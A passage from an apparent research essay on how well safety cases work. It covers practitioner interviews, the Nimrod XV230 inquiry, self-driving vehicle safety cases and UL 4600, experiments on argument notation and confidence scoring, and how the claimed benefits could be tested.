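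Their advice to hospitals makes the clearest choice between aims. British industries share the test that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, but the health service had no equivalent. Teams that found a risk decided for themselves whether to reduce it and by how much, so practice varied widely. A hospital that had to prove it was acceptably safe would have had no agreed standard for doing so.

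Sujan and colleagues suggest that hospitals use safety cases, at least at first, to set out their current risks rather than to demonstrate acceptable safety to a regulator. Researchers had already tried something similar with patient handovers from day to night staff, using the safety case for improvement and communication. Regulators would need to assure hospitals that they will not suffer for describing their risks openly. Sujan and colleagues recommend giving up the use of safety cases for approval so that hospitals can be candid, which suggests they doubted hospitals could have both. However, their judgement concerns an industry with little experience of safety cases, and they did not test it by comparing hospitals that used the two approaches.

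### How far self-reports can be trusted

Practitioners are good sources on what they do and what gets in their way. If several people from different industries say that they can't keep a large safety case up to date, there is little reason to doubt them. One credible account can also show that something is possible. The analyst's account of noticing assumptions without evidence, for example, shows that writing a safety case can improve an engineer's thinking.

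Practitioners who say that writing a safety case made them notice assumptions can't show how often this happens, or whether they would have noticed the same assumptions while compiling a hazard log. They also can't easily judge how much their awareness of risk has changed, since they would have to remember what they failed to notice before. People who have spent months on a document have reason to believe it was worthwhile, and a manufacturer that needs approval has reason to praise the process to its regulator.

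The choice of participants matters as much as their honesty. Cheng and colleagues recruited from personal contacts and people who attended software safety events, and nine of the 45 people they invited took part. Engineers who had given up on safety cases, or whose company kept safety case work separate from theirs, were probably less likely to be invited. An interviewer who asked about the shuttle would contact the consultant and the assessor, who would both truthfully say that the report had helped them communicate. The design engineers could have said that it made no difference to the vehicles, but they would not have been invited because they had nothing to do with safety cases.

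Some studies ask about expected benefits, which is even weaker evidence. In *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), three groups of four employees at a large carmaker completed sentences about how someone in a given role would use a security assurance case. Ten security experts chose and ranked the five most valuable uses, and the researchers then interviewed people whose jobs matched those uses, such as an owner of legal risk. This is a sensible way to learn what a company wants before it designs a process, but the participants were describing cases they might use in future, so their answers don't show whether the cases deliver those benefits.

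Experts can also agree that safety cases are effective when no effect has been measured. Sujan and colleagues concluded that industries had adopted safety cases because making safety reasoning explicit seems obviously better, not because anyone had shown that it works. They found no empirical evidence that regulation is more effective with safety cases than without them. Airliners have extremely low accident rates, although their makers do not have to produce safety cases for certification. A study of the oil and gas industry in Australia and New Zealand found that people there still accepted the safety case as the most effective approach, despite shortcomings in how companies applied it. That finding is about opinion and is compatible with safety cases having no effect on accidents.

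Incident records could supply some evidence that interviews can't, but they are hard to interpret. Significant accidents per mile travelled by trains on British railways continued to fall through privatisation. Sujan and colleagues think safety cases probably helped, but admit that their effect may be very difficult to separate from that of other changes. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients, might have offered a simpler comparison. The US Food and Drug Administration received over 56,000 reports of adverse events with these pumps between 2005 and 2009, and later asked manufacturers for assurance cases. When Sujan and colleagues wrote, the agency had not published figures on the incident rate after that change.

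## What accidents and self-driving deployments show

Incident rates can be hard to interpret, but an inquiry into one accident can trace the history of a single safety case from the contract to the crash, and establish who wrote it, what they left out and who read it. The best-known such inquiry concerned RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, eighteen months after engineers had finished its safety case.

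### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air from a tanker. Eleven minutes later the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor, according to *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an account by the aviation safety consultancy Aerossurance. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar and began to descend, but a Harrier pilot above them saw the Nimrod explode. All 14 people on board died. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic extinguisher, so they could not have fought it.

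The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to investigate the wider causes. He concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and that a hot-air duct had ignited it. The manufacturers had created the hazard in three stages. They fitted the duct in about 1969, extended it to supply a cooling system in about 1979, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989. Fuel that escaped from a relief valve could then run back along the outside of the fuselage, seep in through the joints and reach the duct.

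In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) called the Nimrod loss "a pure technical failure". The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying, is more exact in its *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*. The authority considers it at least as likely as not that no component failed. On the most probable account, the valve and the duct both worked as designed. Testing either part alone would not have revealed the danger, which came from having both in the same aircraft. A safety case that starts from the whole system is supposed to catch this kind of hazard.

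### How the Nimrod safety case was written and reviewed

Regulations of September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod case, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

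BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both. Haddon-Cave found that at the 2004 handover meetings the company gave its customer the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open. QinetiQ sent someone inadequately briefed to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without having read any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's project team had left a relatively junior person to manage the task, and did not read the reports carefully. When the team went through the remaining hazards itself, it classified H73 as "Tolerable".

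The Military Aviation Authority lists statements in the finished case that were false or far too optimistic:

| Statement in the safety case | Actual condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the area | The area had neither |
| The duct is in use only while the engines start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for extra air conditioning |
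| Insulation keeps the surface of the ducting cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some ducting had none, and some insulation was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling leaks about once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had about one leak a fortnight |

Mechanics and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, could have corrected most of these statements. But none of them helped write the case, and very few knew it existed. Engineers could read the complete version on only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

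The case therefore failed to deliver several of the claimed benefits at once. It was not comprehensive, since it overlooked the route from the relief valve to the duct even though fuel had escaped from that valve on earlier flights. It did organise some information correctly, listing H73 with a status that showed nobody had properly assessed it. This helped no one, because the people responsible for checking did not read the reports. The case also did not give the aircraft's maintenance engineers a better understanding of the risks.

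The Nimrod safety case was of some use as a record for accountability, although it met none of its writers' obligations to the crew. Before the accident, the division of work between three organisations let each rely on the others. Afterwards, the records helped Haddon-Cave establish which organisation had left the hazard open, which had called it tolerable and which had approved the work without reading it. He named eight people at the two companies and in the project team who bore primary responsibility for their organisations' failures over the safety case.

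### Haddon-Cave's remedies

The Review recommended that the ministry keep safety cases but change who writes them and what they claim. The armed services and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for front-line operators and mechanics. Each type of aircraft would have one concise case for its whole life, backed by a single list of risks. The Review's six principles were that cases should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

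Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases". The military standard defined a safety case as a compelling, comprehensive and valid case that a system is safe. He proposed instead "reasonable confirmation" that people are keeping risks as low as reasonably practicable. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid had similarly advised him that a case should argue that the risks are under control and indicate where they are not. For the driverless shuttle, the developer's report would begin with the main risks, what the operator does about each and what remains to be done, rather than with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe to carry passengers. The change is meant to reduce confirmation bias, though a writer who wants approval can still claim too readily that the risks are under control.

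The government accepted 80 of the 84 recommendations, 18 of them only in principle, according to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014). It rejected the other four, including the new name. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists the creation of a military aviation authority first among the reforms. The authority began work in April 2010.

The reforms did not fix the problem quickly. The authority's manual reports that safety cases for military aircraft were "all too often" stores of evidence with nothing connecting it to the claim. Its audits found that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a robust case, especially while the ministry was acquiring an aircraft. The authority commissioned research into this, which reported in October 2016, ten years after the accident. It then rewrote its guidance to require an argument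 that begins during acquisition and continues through the aircraft's life.

The Nimrod accident also gives less support than it first appears to for bringing safety case work in-house. The ministry's project team did the third phase of the safety case, when the fatal hazard was classified as "Tolerable", although Haddon-Cave said in his speech that the case was "entirely outsourced" to the manufacturer. Bringing the work in-house would not have prevented this decision unless the people in-house knew the aircraft. The accident gives much stronger support for involving operators and mechanics, because an engineer from Kinloss would have known that the duct was hot throughout the flight.

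Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases in 2017. He called them "invaluable tools in modern risk management" and said they were here to stay. He also warned that they can become a "comfort blanket" for people who would rather not face the risks, and that in some fields they had become part of the problem.

### A bad method or a bad application

Leveson objects that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. If so, the method itself may have led people working on Nimrod to reassure each other when they should have been worried. Another possible explanation is that the method was sound but people applied it badly.

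Haddon-Cave supports the second reading. He concluded that a case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have identified the fire risks, and that the ministry would then have avoided the loss. An adviser approved reports without reading them, and a writer credited the aircraft with a fire extinguisher it didn't have; no theory of safety cases recommends either. H73 also counts against critics of the method, because the safety case process listed the hazard and left it marked as unfinished, and people had to overlook this to approve the case.

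Managers had reasons to overlook it. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the ministry was trying to cut its logistics organisation's costs by 20% in five years while operations in Iraq and Afghanistan increased. In 1998 a review team warned that the Nimrod force was trying to do too much with too few people, but officials dismissed its concerns as "crew-room level" comment. A former senior RAF officer told Haddon-Cave that ambitious officers had once needed a firm grip on airworthiness, but by 2004 they needed a firm grip on their spending instead. These pressures would probably have damaged any other safety work the project team had to do, including checks against prescriptive rules.

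The evidence for the first reading is that the same faults keep recurring. Several years before the Nimrod Review, Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard similar complaints that operators relied on outside consultants and wrote safety cases to satisfy the regulations, and that their auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. An assistant chief inspector of railways told the inquiry that using consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective". In a 2008 article, before Haddon-Cave reported, Kelly, one of the method's main proponents, described seven traps. One was the "apologetic" safety case, in which engineers who have finished a design explain why its defects don't matter. Haddon-Cave found a dozen shortcomings in military safety cases generally, including the habit of giving trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic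 ones. The nuclear regulator, ONR, added the Nimrod lessons as an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

Some features of the method may encourage these faults. Haddon-Cave warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because its writer starts from the goal that the diagram has to support. He had also seen diagrams several yards long whose complexity gave false comfort. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the false statement about the fire extinguisher could have discouraged anyone from thinking further about a fire. An ordinary list of hazards might contain the same mistake, but readers would be less likely to treat it as a considered argument that the aircraft was safe.

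Even so, complacency about the Nimrod began before its safety case. People believed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and the design flaws had gone unnoticed long before anyone had to write a safety case. In November 2004 the duct ruptured on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". Nobody drew the right conclusion, but the safety case was not yet finished, so the completed document cannot have reassured them. To show that the safety case made the crew less safe, a critic would need evidence that someone would have looked for the hazard without it.

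Bad application is the better explanation of this accident, but it is a weaker defence of the method in general, because the organisations that must produce safety cases work with budgets, deadlines and consultants. If they keep making the same mistakes, any estimate of what the requirement will achieve should include those mistakes. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* treats decline into paperwork as an acknowledged risk wherever people adopt safety cases without a change of mindset, which is much harder for a regulator to require than a document.

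Accident inquiries cannot supply that estimate, because they cover only the failures. Suppose 100 systems with safety cases each contain a fatal hazard. If the work on the safety cases reveals 90 of these hazards in time, 10 accidents will follow, and each inquiry will find a safety case that missed the danger. If the work reveals none, 100 inquiries will find the same thing. To tell a good method from a useless one, a reader of the reports would also need to know about the accidents the work prevented.

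The Nimrod's intended successor, the MRA4, may be an example of a hazard caught in time. In September 2010 the ministry was checking the aircraft's safety case when it found a potentially serious design defect, according to *Nimrod MRA.4*, a press report reposted on an aviation forum. A hot-air pipe was close to an uninsulated fuel line. The source is weak, and inspectors who knew what had happened to XV230 had an obvious reason to look there. But such finds rarely lead to a public inquiry, so most of the evidence for safety cases may never become as well known as the evidence against them.

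### Credible and faulty arguments for self-driving vehicles

Unlike the Nimrod's engineers, who drew the wrong conclusion from decades of service records, developers of self-driving vehicles had very little experience to draw on when they began to write safety cases. In *Credible Autonomy Safety Argumentation*, Kane, Black and Koopman (2019) collected lessons from the good and bad arguments they had seen, mostly for ground vehicles. Developers commonly argued from compliance with a standard written for conventional systems, from a record of safe use, from road tests, from simulation or from formal verification (mathematical proof that software meets its specification).

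A safety case can reasonably start by arguing from standards. Kane and colleagues considered ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, typically appropriate for safety-critical software in cars. But a developer who argues that a standard is adequate because it has produced safe systems before has to show that this record applies to the new system. A standard for cars with human drivers may be of little use for judging software that has to recognise pedestrians. Assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" was the same kind of mistake, because its long record did not rule out a rare combination of fuel and heat.

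Another weakness of simulation is that running a set of trips, fixing every fault and repeating the same trips until the vehicle passes shows only that it is free of the faults those trips can reveal. Kane and colleagues call this the "pesticide paradox", a term from software testing. The same problem affects track tests, so a credible argument needs fresh tests of either kind after each round of fixes. If the shuttle's developer corrected the three late stops among its 400 runs and then repeated the identical runs without a failure, the result would be much weaker evidence than 400 successful runs with new positions, clothing and weather.

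Other faults were in the design, and a safety case could hide or expose them. In one faulty design, the emergency button that lets a human supervisor take over sends its signal to the computer that drives the vehicle. Kane and colleagues explain that if the computer fails, the button may fail too. A credible design gives the button an independent way to make the vehicle safe. In another faulty design, the developer assumes that the driving software can cope with any mechanical malfunction, as a human driver is supposed to. Kane and colleagues recommend that engineers analyse each malfunction, including those that have already occurred in ordinary production cars, such as sudden acceleration, slow brakes, loss of headlights and a drivetrain that reports the wrong direction of travel.

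These lessons come from people who worked at Carnegie Mellon University and a safety company and had seen the cases first-hand. They wrote that such faults had appeared in "numerous safety cases". This shows that developers made these mistakes before 2019, but not how common the mistakes were, and current cases may be different.

Road tests with a human supervisor need their own safety argument. Koopman and Osyk (2019) warn in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* that supervision can become less effective as the software improves. Suppose a vehicle makes a dangerous mistake every 10 hours and an alert supervisor corrects 99% of them. An uncorrected mistake then occurs about every 1,000 hours. If better software makes a mistake only every 100 hours, but the supervisor grows bored and corrects only 80%, an uncorrected mistake occurs every 500 hours,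 so the test is twice as dangerous even though the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. Koopman (2019), presenting the same work, says that a credible case has to show that the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, that the supervisor deals adequately with failures, and that the failures follow a pattern a person can supervise.

### The Uber crash and UL 4600

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving car being tested with a human supervisor struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the supervisor had been looking at her phone. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving.

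The Board named the supervisor's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its poor oversight of supervisors and its failure to deal with the complacency that automation produces. These findings closely match the points that Koopman and Osyk say a developer should argue. They support the claim that Uber needed to do this reasoning, but they don't show that writing it down as a safety case would have kept the supervisor watching the road. The Nimrod's safety case was also required to consider the risk of fire, and it didn't prevent one.

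Uber published a framework for a safety case in 2019, after the crash. It was a GSN diagram whose main claim was that the company's self-driving vehicles were acceptably safe. The supporting claims covered the vehicles' normal driving, response to failures, improvement over time and resistance to misuse, as well as the company's trustworthiness. The framework showed what Uber intended to argue, but it did not include the test results and analyses that would support the claims.

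In 2020 the American standards body UL published UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products. Koopman led the drafting, and developers who follow the standard are supposed to avoid many of the faults he and his colleagues had described. It requires a safety case with explicit claims, argument and evidence, and lists many topics that the writer must address or justify omitting. An assessor independent of the developer must check the case. Once vehicles are on the road, the developer must monitor indicators that could show that an assumption in the case is false.

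UL 4600 does not prescribe a set of driving tests or an acceptable crash rate, so the shuttle's developer could follow it and still have to defend the choice of 400 track runs. The standard's lists make it harder to forget a whole topic, such as what happens after a collision. But they could also lead to one of Kelly's traps, a safety case that addresses a standard clause by clause without making a convincing argument about the particular vehicle. Much depends on the assessor, as QinetiQ's role in the Nimrod case illustrates.

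### What published safety cases have achieved

Other companies followed Uber. Aurora, which bought Uber's self-driving unit, published a framework with a very similar structure in 2021. In 2023, Waymo described how it builds and judges a case that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. In 2025, Aurora began running driverless trucks in Texas after announcing that it had completed their safety case.

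The public learns more from publications like these than from a slogan about safety. Readers can see which kinds of risk a company recognises and object if one is missing. Other developers can copy the structure, which may matter more in practice. But readers mostly cannot see the evidence, the reviewers' objections, the unresolved hazards or managers' reasons for accepting them. If the shuttle's developer published only its GSN diagram, passengers would learn that the vehicle comes to a safe stop when a part fails, but they could not find out that a stop in the middle of an ambulance entrance counted as safe.

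In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also struck her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over ordinarily reduces risk after a collision, but here it added to her injuries. A law firm that investigated for Cruise found that the car's system had mistaken the impact for a collision from the side. Like the Nimrod's duct and valve, the manoeuvre was dangerous because of the circumstances.

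California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits that month, saying that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented information about them. The investigators found that Cruise staff had failed to tell officials plainly about the dragging. The regulator acted on the crash and what the company said about it, without needing to find a flaw in a published argument. This is direct evidence about candour but much weaker evidence about the value of safety cases, since neither the suspension nor the investigation tested whether a better argument would have led engineers to foresee the second movement.

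There is also little evidence that published safety cases have persuaded regulators. Companies in the United States could deploy self-driving vehicles in many places without a federal regulator approving a safety case, so Aurora's completed case was mainly a basis for its own decision. In January 2025 the federal road safety agency proposed a voluntary programme in which independent assessors would examine a developer's safety case and its system for managing safety. Britain's code of practice for trials asks developers to prepare a detailed case and publish a shorter version. Both arrangements address the problem that a developer's framework can be public while its evidence stays private, but the American one relies on assessors, who still have few systematic methods for judging a safety case.

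Outsiders will find it hardest to establish whether the safety cases changed the vehicles. A company could show that they did by publishing an early draft, the objection that defeated one of the draft's claims, and the change engineers made as a result. A finished framework leaves out that history, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the engineers redesigned the vehicle because of it or, like the people at Kinloss, never saw it.

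## Experiments and how the claims could be tested

In an experiment, researchers can watch engineers at work and compare those who write a safety case with those who don't, neither of which is possible by reading a finished framework. But there are few experiments on safety cases. When Habli and colleagues reviewed the evidence in 2020, they found literature reviews, interviews, and accounts of big projects that were "little more than detailed anecdotes". Most of the relevant experiments are about arguments in other fields, or about a single feature of a safety case.

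### What researchers have tested

The closest thing to a test of structured argument itself involved software for information analysts. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism*, by Cheikes, Lehner and colleagues, tested whether Toulmin's model helped people evaluate and communicate the arguments in two articles of about 2,000 words each. It helped with only one. Participants found it difficult to put an argument into Toulmin's terms, and their versions of the same text varied greatly. If safety engineers' versions vary as much, an assessor's verdict on the driverless shuttle could depend partly on which engineer drew the argument diagram.

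Experiments on diagrams have had mixed results. In *On the Visualisation of Argumentation Graphs to Support Text Interpretation* (2023), 25 participants used diagrams of arguments to interpret texts, and the diagrams had a positive effect overall. But in experiments with master's students, Labunets, Massacci and Tedeschi report that tables were better than a diagram with icons for understanding security risks. These results may not conflict, since a list of risks suits a table better than a chain of reasoning does.

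The best format may also depend on the reader. *Assurance Arguments for the Non-Graphically-Inclined* cites psychological research in which people who knew little about a subject benefited from fully explicit text, while those who knew more learned better when they had to fill in some steps themselves. The shuttle's operations manager and its assessor might therefore need different versions, and testing only one kind of reader could lead researchers to recommend the wrong format for the other.

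Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested experimentally whether the notation used for a safety argument influences its structure. This matters if one notation encourages writers to argue for a conclusion they have already reached. However, a difference in structure would not by itself show that writers who used one notation found more faults.

To measure how well reviewers find flaws, a researcher has to know how many flaws there are. That number is unknown for the safety cases that Greenwell, Holloway and Knight studied in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, because nobody had planted the fallacies in them. A researcher could plant ten mistakes in the shuttle case, such as a claim about rainy days supported only by tests on a dry track, and ask assessors to find them. The researcher would also have to count false alarms, because an assessor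 who objected to everything would find all ten.

The research organisation Ought (2020) ran a similar experiment with arguments unrelated to safety engineering. Judges evaluated trees of claims one part at a time, and could tell some valid arguments from invalid ones. When the top claim had no levels of argument beneath it, their judgements were no better than chance. This modestly supports the idea that breaking an argument into parts helps a reviewer, though Ought calls the analysis exploratory.

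Nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison of engineering teams that had to write a safety case with teams that did not. Testing most of the claimed benefits would require such a comparison.

### Putting a number on confidence

Researchers have looked more closely at methods for calculating how much confidence a safety argument deserves, mostly through analysis rather than experiments. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) examined twelve methods from fifteen papers. Five of the methods use Bayesian belief networks, six use Dempster-Shafer theory or related approaches, and one takes a weighted average. Proponents had usually supported their method with one example in which it gave a plausible answer.

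Graydon and Holloway first tried to reproduce each paper's own example. They then changed the example to look for an implausible answer, because a single one shows that a method can fail, whereas a single plausible answer cannot show that it is reliable. They kept the original weights and formulas where they could, so that a proponent could not easily accuse them of misusing the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve papers. Of the other three, two had no worked example that they could reproduce, and one had an unsuitable example.

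One counterexample is to a method by Ayoub and colleagues, in which an analyst scores each item of evidence for sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty. The three scores add up to 1. Graydon and Holloway extended the original example from two hazards to 21. Mathematical proofs support the claims that engineers have eliminated the first 20 hazards, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.8. A fault tree and some test results support the claim about the last hazard, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The method averages these scores with equal weights:

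(20 × 0.8 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.801

Now suppose that someone entered the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, so the proof does not show what it was meant to. The sufficiency of that proof falls to 0.05, and the average becomes

(19 × 0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 21 ≈ 0.765

The overall score has barely changed, although one hazard now has almost no support. Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument because its uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. Here the uncertainty is only 0.096, so the argument passes. In another version, hazard 21 occurs far more often in the operating records than the limit allows, and the argument still scores 0.777. Safe doors do not protect a pedestrian in front of the shuttle, but an average lets good evidence about some hazards hide bad evidence about others.

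The score also depends on how the analyst counts hazards. If the analyst describes the first 19 hazards as one, the system and the evidence stay the same, but there are now only three scores to average:

(0.8 + 0.05 + 0.815) / 3 = 0.555

Graydon and Holloway print 0.079 for this version rather than 0.555, apparently because they divided by 21 instead of 3. They therefore conclude that the method would now reject the argument. With the correct figures, the uncertainty is about 0.07, so the argument would still pass. Even so, a fall from 0.765 to 0.555 is hard to justify when only the labels have changed.

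Multiplying the scores, as another of the twelve methods does for some kinds of argument, would prevent strong evidence from hiding weak evidence. But it would also give a very low score to an argument that covers many hazards, even if each is well controlled. The original version, with all its proofs intact, would score 0.8²⁰ × 0.815, or less than 0.01.

Other counterexamples are simpler. One method rates a list of hazards on whether the people who wrote and checked it were independent, whether they attended workshops, and whether there is information on their competence. A list written and checked by two engineers with a long record of incompetence could get the top rating, because that record counts as information on their competence. With another method, lowering confidence in the completeness of the hazard list from 99.9% to 0.1% reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90%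 to 86%.

Proponents of two methods had collected evidence from people. Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge arguments. Their method's results differed from the students' answers by roughly one step on a verbal scale, about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. This is encouraging, but they used the same experiment to set the method's parameters and to check its accuracy. In the other study, 21 safety experts saw a presentation about the other method, and 13 agreed that it would make assessments more accurate. Their answers show what they expected, and they may have wanted to please the researchers.

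None of this shows that the methods do worse than unaided judgement, since a tired assessor could also overlook one failed proof among 21. Graydon and Holloway accept that an imperfect method might still be better on average, but say its proponents must show this with controlled experiments or historical studies. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, and whether different acceptable arguments about the same system get similar scores. Researchers could also check whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

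### Why accident rates are a poor measure

Accidents are too rare to be a useful measure in most comparisons. Suppose shuttles without safety cases seriously injure someone once in a million trips, and safety cases halve the rate. If each group of shuttles makes *n* million trips, the expected numbers of injuries are *n* and *n*/2. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance equal to their mean, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about √(1.5*n*).

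To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs an expected difference of about 2.8 standard deviations:

*n*/2 = 2.8 × √(1.5*n*), so *n* ≈ 47

Each group therefore has to make 47 million trips. A shuttle that makes 70 trips a day makes about 25,000 a year, so the study would take almost 19 years with 100 shuttles in each group. For a failure that happens once in a billion flight hours, each group would need 47 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 15,000 years.

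A convincing study would need many projects as well as many trips. If the 100 shuttles in each group shared a design, the researcher would have compared only two designs and one safety case. The result might show which design was safer, but not whether the safety case was the reason, because the company that wrote it might also have had better engineers.

Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, discuss the same difficulties for software safety standards. They argue that relying on an untested standard is an experiment, and an unplanned one unless somebody collects the right data. Defects are easier to compare than accidents because they are more common, but one company may log every defect while another logs only those found after the first round of tests. Companies may also refuse to release their logs for fear of helping competitors or attracting lawsuits.

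Researchers need to decide what it means for a standard to "work" before choosing what to count. Graydon and Holloway describe four meanings: the standard might limit uncertainty about safety, prevent particular mistakes, make developers more competent, or give certifiers a tool for demanding improvements. A safety case could work in the last sense even if its argument were poor. For example, the transport authority could use a weak claim about rain to make the shuttle's developer test on a wet track. A researcher who only graded the argument would miss this benefit.

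Researchers can also study the text of a standard, how companies apply it, or the combination of techniques they use to meet it. The text is easy to obtain, but what people do may differ from it. Studying only the techniques can miss the effect of the certification process, such as engineers taking more care because they expect an outside audit.

Researchers can test individual safety-case techniques instead of measuring the overall effect of safety cases. This makes controlled experiments easier, though a technique may work only in combination with others. Researchers can also test a necessary condition, such as whether assessors have the skills and education to judge a safety argument. Approval based on safety cases is unlikely to work as intended if assessors lack them. Finding that assessors are qualified would remove that objection, but it wouldn't show that safety cases make anything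 safer. Researchers can also check whether a new requirement has reduced a known type of failure, although the requirement may have created new problems elsewhere.

### Theories of how safety cases work

Habli and colleagues propose organising this research around explanations of how safety cases affect engineers' behaviour. They call the usual claims "variance theories" because each links changes in one thing, such as awareness of risk, to changes in another, such as the use of safety cases. Graydon's template for hypotheses, described earlier, produces claims of this kind. A "process theory" instead sets out the steps by which a practice produces its effects.

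For the shuttle, a process theory might be that an engineer has to define "safe stop", notices the ambulance entrance, persuades her manager to pay for a reserve battery, and checks that the battery can move a stranded shuttle. A researcher can observe each step without waiting for a shuttle to delay an ambulance. Habli and colleagues say that because experiments are expensive, researchers need process theories to identify the few practical studies that would be informative. If experiments were cheap, researchers might manage with variance theories alone.

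They also reject the standard test against a null hypothesis of no effect. Writing a safety case almost certainly has some effect, if only because it takes money from other safety work. Researchers should therefore compare rival theories, including some that are quite negative. For example, writing the case might make engineers reconsider the design, or it might reassure them and use up time they would have spent on testing. If the first theory is right, design changes should follow soon after engineers find gaps in a draft, whereas under the second, the wording of the draft should change while the design stays the same. Dated drafts and design records could help distinguish between the two.

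Habli and colleagues would prioritize theories that practitioners believe, especially those that contribute most to their acceptance of safety cases. Studying a belief that nobody holds is unlikely to change anyone's practice. They also want researchers to start by observing how people work, to avoid testing solutions to problems that engineers don't have.

A useful result might add a condition to a theory, for example that safety cases help only when developers expect a rigorous review. It might also remove a step from the theory. In one hypothetical example from Habli and colleagues, researchers search several organisations and find no evidence that accidents ever change the overall structure of a safety case. Anyone who claimed that safety cases help companies learn from accidents would then have to explain how. Habli and colleagues expect individual studies to be small and open to error,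 so they want each one to revise a shared theory that later studies can build on.

Habli and colleagues give the McDermid Square as an example of a theory that includes context. It calls for more argument, evidence and independence when the problem and the solution are less familiar. The square is advice about how much work to do, and does not show that the work helps. To test it, they turn it into a prediction that a more rigorous argument will help much more with a novel system than with a familiar one.

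### Wheel braking and autonomous taxiing

The proposed study is about aircraft software, and compares three ways of justifying that the software performs its function safely:

- A safety case with an explicit argument in GSN, which engineers maintain in a commercial software tool.
- A detailed hazard log, in table form, which shows that every risk is low or tolerable.
- The records required by DO-178C, the guidelines for airliner software, including a prose summary of what the developers did.

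Only the safety case contains an explicit argument. The hazard log and the DO-178C records are credible alternatives because they may lead to the same outcomes without one.

The intermediate outcome is how well people understand and control the ways software failures contribute to hazards. Researchers would measure it with surveys, interviews and observation of safety engineers, software engineers, systems engineers and independent assessors. The long-term outcome is fewer safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Researchers would count these events from safety reports.

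Habli and colleagues apply this design to two systems. One is wheel-braking software in a commercial aircraft with human pilots. The software follows fixed rules, and its developers wrote it to an established coding standard. The other is software that taxis an unmanned aircraft around an airport by itself. They suggest as plausible hypotheses that a clearer and more rigorous argument has very little effect on safety events for wheel braking but reduces them for taxiing.

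Engineers know from long experience how wheel brakes fail, so a hazard log may already contain nearly everything a safety argument would reveal. For autonomous taxiing, by contrast, the developers have to explain why the software will recognise a fuel truck parked in an unusual place. If a table simply lists that risk as "tolerable", readers may not notice that the developers lack a good reason for saying so.

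The two systems also differ in ways other than novelty. Habli and colleagues list other influences that researchers should record, including the complexity of the system and its environment, existing regulations, the maturity of the company's safety management, and how independent the safety engineers are from the developers. For example, if the taxiing team's safety engineers were more independent, that might explain a benefit that seemed to come from the argument.

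The researchers would also need to control for total effort. Airliner developers who already follow DO-178C would probably write a GSN case in addition to their existing records. If they then found more hazards, the extra working days could be the reason. A fair comparison would give teams that don't write a case the same number of extra days for whatever safety work they preferred.

Five years might be long enough if safety events are much more common than accidents. Suppose software causes one event per 100,000 flight hours and a safety case halves the rate. By the same calculation as for the shuttle, each group needs 4.7 million hours, or about 310 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for five years. That is feasible for wheel braking in a large commercial fleet, but much harder for a new unmanned aircraft. The long-term outcome would therefore be hardest to measure where Habli and colleagues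 expect the largest benefit.

### Measuring whether one benefit harms another

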